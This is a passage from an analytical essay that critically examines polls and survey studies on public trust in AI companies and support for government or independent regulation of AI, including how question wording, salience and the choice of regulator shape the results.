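*Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS concluded that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's results were similar, with 47% choosing to slow and 30% choosing to stop the development of powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. The two polls were taken within about ten days of each other and asked different questions, so the CBS poll does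 not provide the missing "before" figure for trust in AI leaders.

Two separate samples can also differ by chance even when nobody has changed their mind, and interviewing the same people twice would remove that doubt. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Weighted Toplines* (2026) come from such a panel, in which 1,241 of the 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July had also taken part in February and March. A panel can show how many people moved in each direction, which a steady overall percentage may hide. But the first interviews have to take place before the event, and nobody knows when the next event will happen.

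Quinnipiac may have carried out such a first survey by accident. On 29 September, two days after the poll's interviews ended, President Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to police themselves. Claims Journal reports that their voluntary measures include third-party safety assessments and stricter internal controls. Repeating the question that found the 74% with little or no trust in AI leaders, in the same words, would show whether trust has risen since the companies made these promises, though any change could have other causes, including the midterm elections.

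## Whether distrust of companies supports outside regulation

Campaigners have used polls to argue for AI regulation since at least the spring of 2023. Tech Oversight Project issued a press release that May, on the day Sam Altman testified to the Senate. *By 2-to-1 margin, voters nationwide want Congress to regulate AI* reported that 41% of voters wanted Congress to be the driving force behind AI rules, while 20% wanted technology companies to be. It added that a third of Americans were still undecided.

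The consumer group Public Citizen made the case at greater length in its April 2026 report, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*. The report lists more than 20 polls and places any lawmaker aligned with the industry "on the wrong side of public opinion". Two months later, the AI Policy Institute concluded from its own survey that most voters prefer "binding oversight" to the alternatives.

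These documents argue that the public distrusts AI companies, so it wants someone outside them to make the rules and accepts the government in that role, and that lawmakers should act. The polls support the claim of distrust, but each of the other claims needs its own evidence. For example, Public Citizen's memo says that Americans reject self-regulation "by a 6-1 margin". That ratio fits AIPI's 2023 finding on trust in executives, whom 82% distrusted and 13% reportedly trusted. In the same poll, 56% supported a federal agency.

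### Whether people want outside rules

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters in five different ways to choose between stricter and looser oversight. The percentages come from the institute's toplines.

| Stricter option | Looser option | Stricter | Looser | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety measures | No regulation of AI producers | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Government focus on safety review | Government focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% |
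| Formal safety review before release | Companies test their own models, and government steps in after problems | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required government review | Voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The stricter option had its largest lead, 78% to 8%, when the alternative was "no regulation", under which users would bear all the responsibility for illegal activity and the producers of AI models would face no new rules. Defenders of self-regulation usually propose more than this, such as having companies write their own safety standards. The result is therefore evidence of opposition to leaving AI alone, but not necessarily to self-regulation. When AIPI described company-led standards instead, support for the looser option was three times as high, at 24%.

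Support for a ban on more powerful AI systems depended heavily on the alternative offered. Respondents preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety measures to a ban by 66% to 21%. AIPI sensibly interprets the 63% as opposition to having no rules rather than support for prohibition.

The question on whether standards should be led by government or by companies comes closest to measuring support for self-regulation. AIPI first gave respondents an argument for each side, that companies understand the technology best and that the risks could affect the public and national security. The wording and question order may still have favored the government option. Only the government's standards were described as "clear", and in the published order the question follows five others about reviewing AI for safety, some of which mention cyberattacks and bioweapons.

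The AI Policy Institute acknowledges on its summary page that the size of the majority "depends on the question". It responds to critics that the stricter side won all eight of its questions about federal oversight, with at least 59% each time. This is good evidence that no single loaded phrase produced the majority, but less convincing evidence that voters would choose federal oversight from a longer list.

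The AI Policy Institute's publicity has sometimes been less careful. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, its release on a June 2024 poll, reports that voters considered "four high level approaches" to AI, and that 80% preferred mandatory safety measures with government certification and 24% preferred self-regulation. These two figures add up to 104% before counting the other two approaches, so they can't come from a question on which each voter picked one answer.

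AIPI may have offered the approaches two at a time, as it did seven months later in the poll reported in AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025). Respondents to that later poll preferred safety mandates to no regulation by 73% to 7% and to a ban by 58% to 20%, and they preferred a ban to no regulation by 48% to 18%. Support for each option therefore depended on the alternative. In its memo, Public Citizen quotes the 73% and says that only 7% of Americans want no regulation, but 18% chose it when the alternative was a ban.

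Critics of advocacy polling say that sponsors get the majorities they want by choosing the wording, and a Fox News poll from December 2025 seems to support them. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that when registered voters could choose among several overseers for AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. Public Citizen cites this poll but leaves out that the industry was the most popular single answer.

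But the Fox result is close to AIPI's when its three government answers are combined. They add up to 61%, compared with 28% for the industry, and AIPI, which offered only one government answer, found a split of 62% to 24%. An advocate can fairly cite both polls as evidence that most voters want rules from outside the industry, but not that most want Congress in particular to write them.

### Whether distrust is the reason

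People might want outside rules for reasons unrelated to distrust, such as a belief that every powerful technology needs rules, however honest its makers are. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied what people want from AI rules and which attitudes go with wanting them. They used online panels to survey 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025.

The main part of their study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Because the variation is random, researchers can measure how much each feature affects the choice. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in three ways:

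- The purpose was either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation.
- The authors of the rules were either government authorities or technology firms.
- The rules applied either nationally or internationally.

Safety had the largest effect on people's choices. They chose about 56% of the proposals aimed at safety and 44% of those aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 points. They also preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms, but by only 3 points.

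The 3-point gap is the difference in how often people chose government and company proposals, averaged over the proposals' other features. It does not show that voters were almost evenly split. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same kind of author, so those choices could not show a preference between kinds of author. The gap implies that people chose the government proposal about 53% of the time when it was paired with a company one.

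The 53% is how often people chose the government's proposal, not the share of people who prefer government. It could arise if 6% of people always chose the government's proposal and everyone else ignored the author. It could also arise if most people mildly preferred government but cared more about safety, because they would choose a company's safety proposal over a government's innovation proposal, and that choice would count against government. The experiment is good evidence that the purpose of the rules matters more to people than who writes them. It can't contradict AIPI's 62%, which comes from asking people directly about standards and who should set them.

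People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred that government rather than companies write the rules for AI, while Brazilians leaned slightly towards companies and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, people in the seven countries as a whole had no clear preference.

Many people may also form their view while answering. The preference for government was 4 points stronger in the second set of proposals than in the first, and 3 points stronger in the third. Since it averaged about 3 points, it must have been close to 1 point in the first set. People who have just started thinking about who should regulate AI may barely favour either side.

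Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in technology firms did not predict whether people agreed that AI "requires regulation". People who trusted the firms more had a weaker preference for government to write the rules, though even they slightly preferred it. These findings weaken the argument that distrust of companies leads people to support regulation, but they help the case for regulation because they suggest that support would survive if companies became more trusted.

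An earlier American study suggests the opposite. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions, while people who trusted the government or saw AI as risky were more inclined to support them.

The two studies asked about different things. Bullock and colleagues examined support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, which would cost the companies a lot. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation at all. A person who trusts OpenAI could easily agree that it does and still oppose a ban.

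Their calculations may also explain some of the difference. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who saw AI as equally risky. If distrust of companies makes people more afraid of AI, and that fear makes them want regulation, comparing only people who are equally afraid would hide the effect of distrust. Still, neither study can show that distrust causes support for rules, since someone who dislikes regulation in general might trust companies for that reason.

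### Whether people accept the government as rule-maker

Many people who distrust AI companies also doubt the government, as Pew found, so some voters may choose government-led standards only as the lesser evil. In October 2026 a progressive polling project let people choose from a wider range of regulators. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports which three they trusted most to regulate AI:

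| Regulator | Chosen among the three most trusted |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Two-thirds of adults in this survey wanted more regulation, but only one-third chose a new federal agency, even though each person could pick three options. Many people who choose government-led standards in AIPI's polls would probably prefer independent experts if that were an option. Advocates who cite the AIPI result as a mandate for a federal regulator assume that voters would accept their second choice.

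However, independent experts could not compel a company to do anything unless a law gave them the power. Someone who wants experts to judge AI models may therefore also want the government to require companies to submit to their judgment. A 2025 Gallup survey, quoted by Public Citizen, suggests that this combination is common. In it, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, so at least 52% wanted both.

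Politicians are less popular than experts. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a research centre with a probability panel. In the survey, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% in the same poll disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

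Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that in another September poll, by the New York Times and Siena, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. That leaves at most 18% for any other answer, less than half the share who chose "neither" in the AP-NORC poll. Many voters who favor one party on AI may still distrust both.

The usual reply is that people can want rules from a body they distrust. A driver may think the highway department is badly run and still want speed limits. The AP-NORC poll supports this. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. At least 19% of adults must have held that view while trusting neither the companies nor the government, and the true share is probably larger.

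Doubts about the government may also reflect a wish for more regulation. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it had done too much. People who doubt the government will regulate AI effectively may expect it to be too weak, so their doubts are not an argument for leaving the companies alone.

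This reply explains why distrust of government need not reduce demand for rules, but it gives less reason to think people would be happy with a government regulator. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, trust in government made no difference to support for regulation, but people who trusted government less had a weaker preference for government over companies. Trust in companies worked in a similar way. Both kinds of trust seem to affect who people want to regulate AI more than whether they want it regulated.

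The public might accept a permanent office more readily than whichever politicians are in power. In its June survey, AIPI described the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, and explained that a future administration could abolish it. After hearing arguments for and against, 64% of respondents supported establishing the office in law and 17% opposed it. Support was almost equal among Democrats and Republicans. But the office tests models under agreements with the companies, so this result doesn't show support for giving it power over them.

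### Whether lawmakers should act

Lawmakers have limited time, and they have more reason to act on an opinion if voters care about the issue. Pollsters use "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A voter may tell a pollster that she wants strict AI rules but choose a candidate for his views on inflation. AIPI admitted in its 2024 release that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

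The most striking evidence that voters give AI low priority comes from Who Decides, a group that wants more regulation. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, founded the group in September 2026. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about in a poll for the group. The result is more credible because the group would not have wanted it.

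A poll's sponsor can also have a stake in its results, not only in its wording. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* describes two rival campaign groups that each polled voters in Bores's primary. The polls had "starkly different results", and each group said its own spending was making a difference. A legislator who sees only one side's poll should ask what the other side has found.

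AI was quickly becoming more important to voters, though. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, and the share including AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. AI was then level with crime and taxes, but well behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). An issue can be a priority for a fifth of adults and still come last on a list of 13, especially if most of the others are long-established concerns.

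AIPI's June survey found that 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect this without caring more about AI themselves. An older AIPI result in Public Citizen's memo is similarly limited. It found that 76% preferred a candidate who supports AI regulation, but in a real election voters would also consider the candidate's party and views on other issues, such as taxes.

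Majority support for regulation can achieve little, as gun laws show. Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, points out that most Americans want stricter gun laws and nearly 90% support background checks, yet Congress rarely acts. The usual explanation is that a well-funded lobby outspends an unorganised majority. AI companies and their investors can also afford to lobby. Bores lost his primary after a group funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent more than $7.6 million against him, though money from Anthropic helped fund a campaign supporting him.

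These reasons suggest that lawmakers won't act, but whether they should is a separate question. Advocates of regulation can argue that representatives ought to respond to a large and lasting majority even when few people will base their vote on the issue, and that waiting until voters care more may mean waiting for a serious accident. Opponents can argue that lawmakers should use their own judgement on a technical subject that most voters have thought little about, particularly when a rule might slow useful research or help foreign competitors.

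Some pollsters partly address that objection by telling people about the drawbacks of regulation. AIPI's June question about a bill to mandate safety tests included the argument that the tests would slow innovation and give the government too much control, and 71% still supported the bill, while 13% opposed it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent standards even if they slowed development. But neither question specified how long the delay would be, and voters who would accept a delay of a month might not accept one of five years.

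A majority can favor regulation without favoring any particular bill. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to rate the proposals on a seven-point scale, even the less popular features, including rules written by technology firms, received average ratings above the midpoint. A lawmaker could therefore find public support for several quite different laws, some of which would leave the companies with much of the control they have now.
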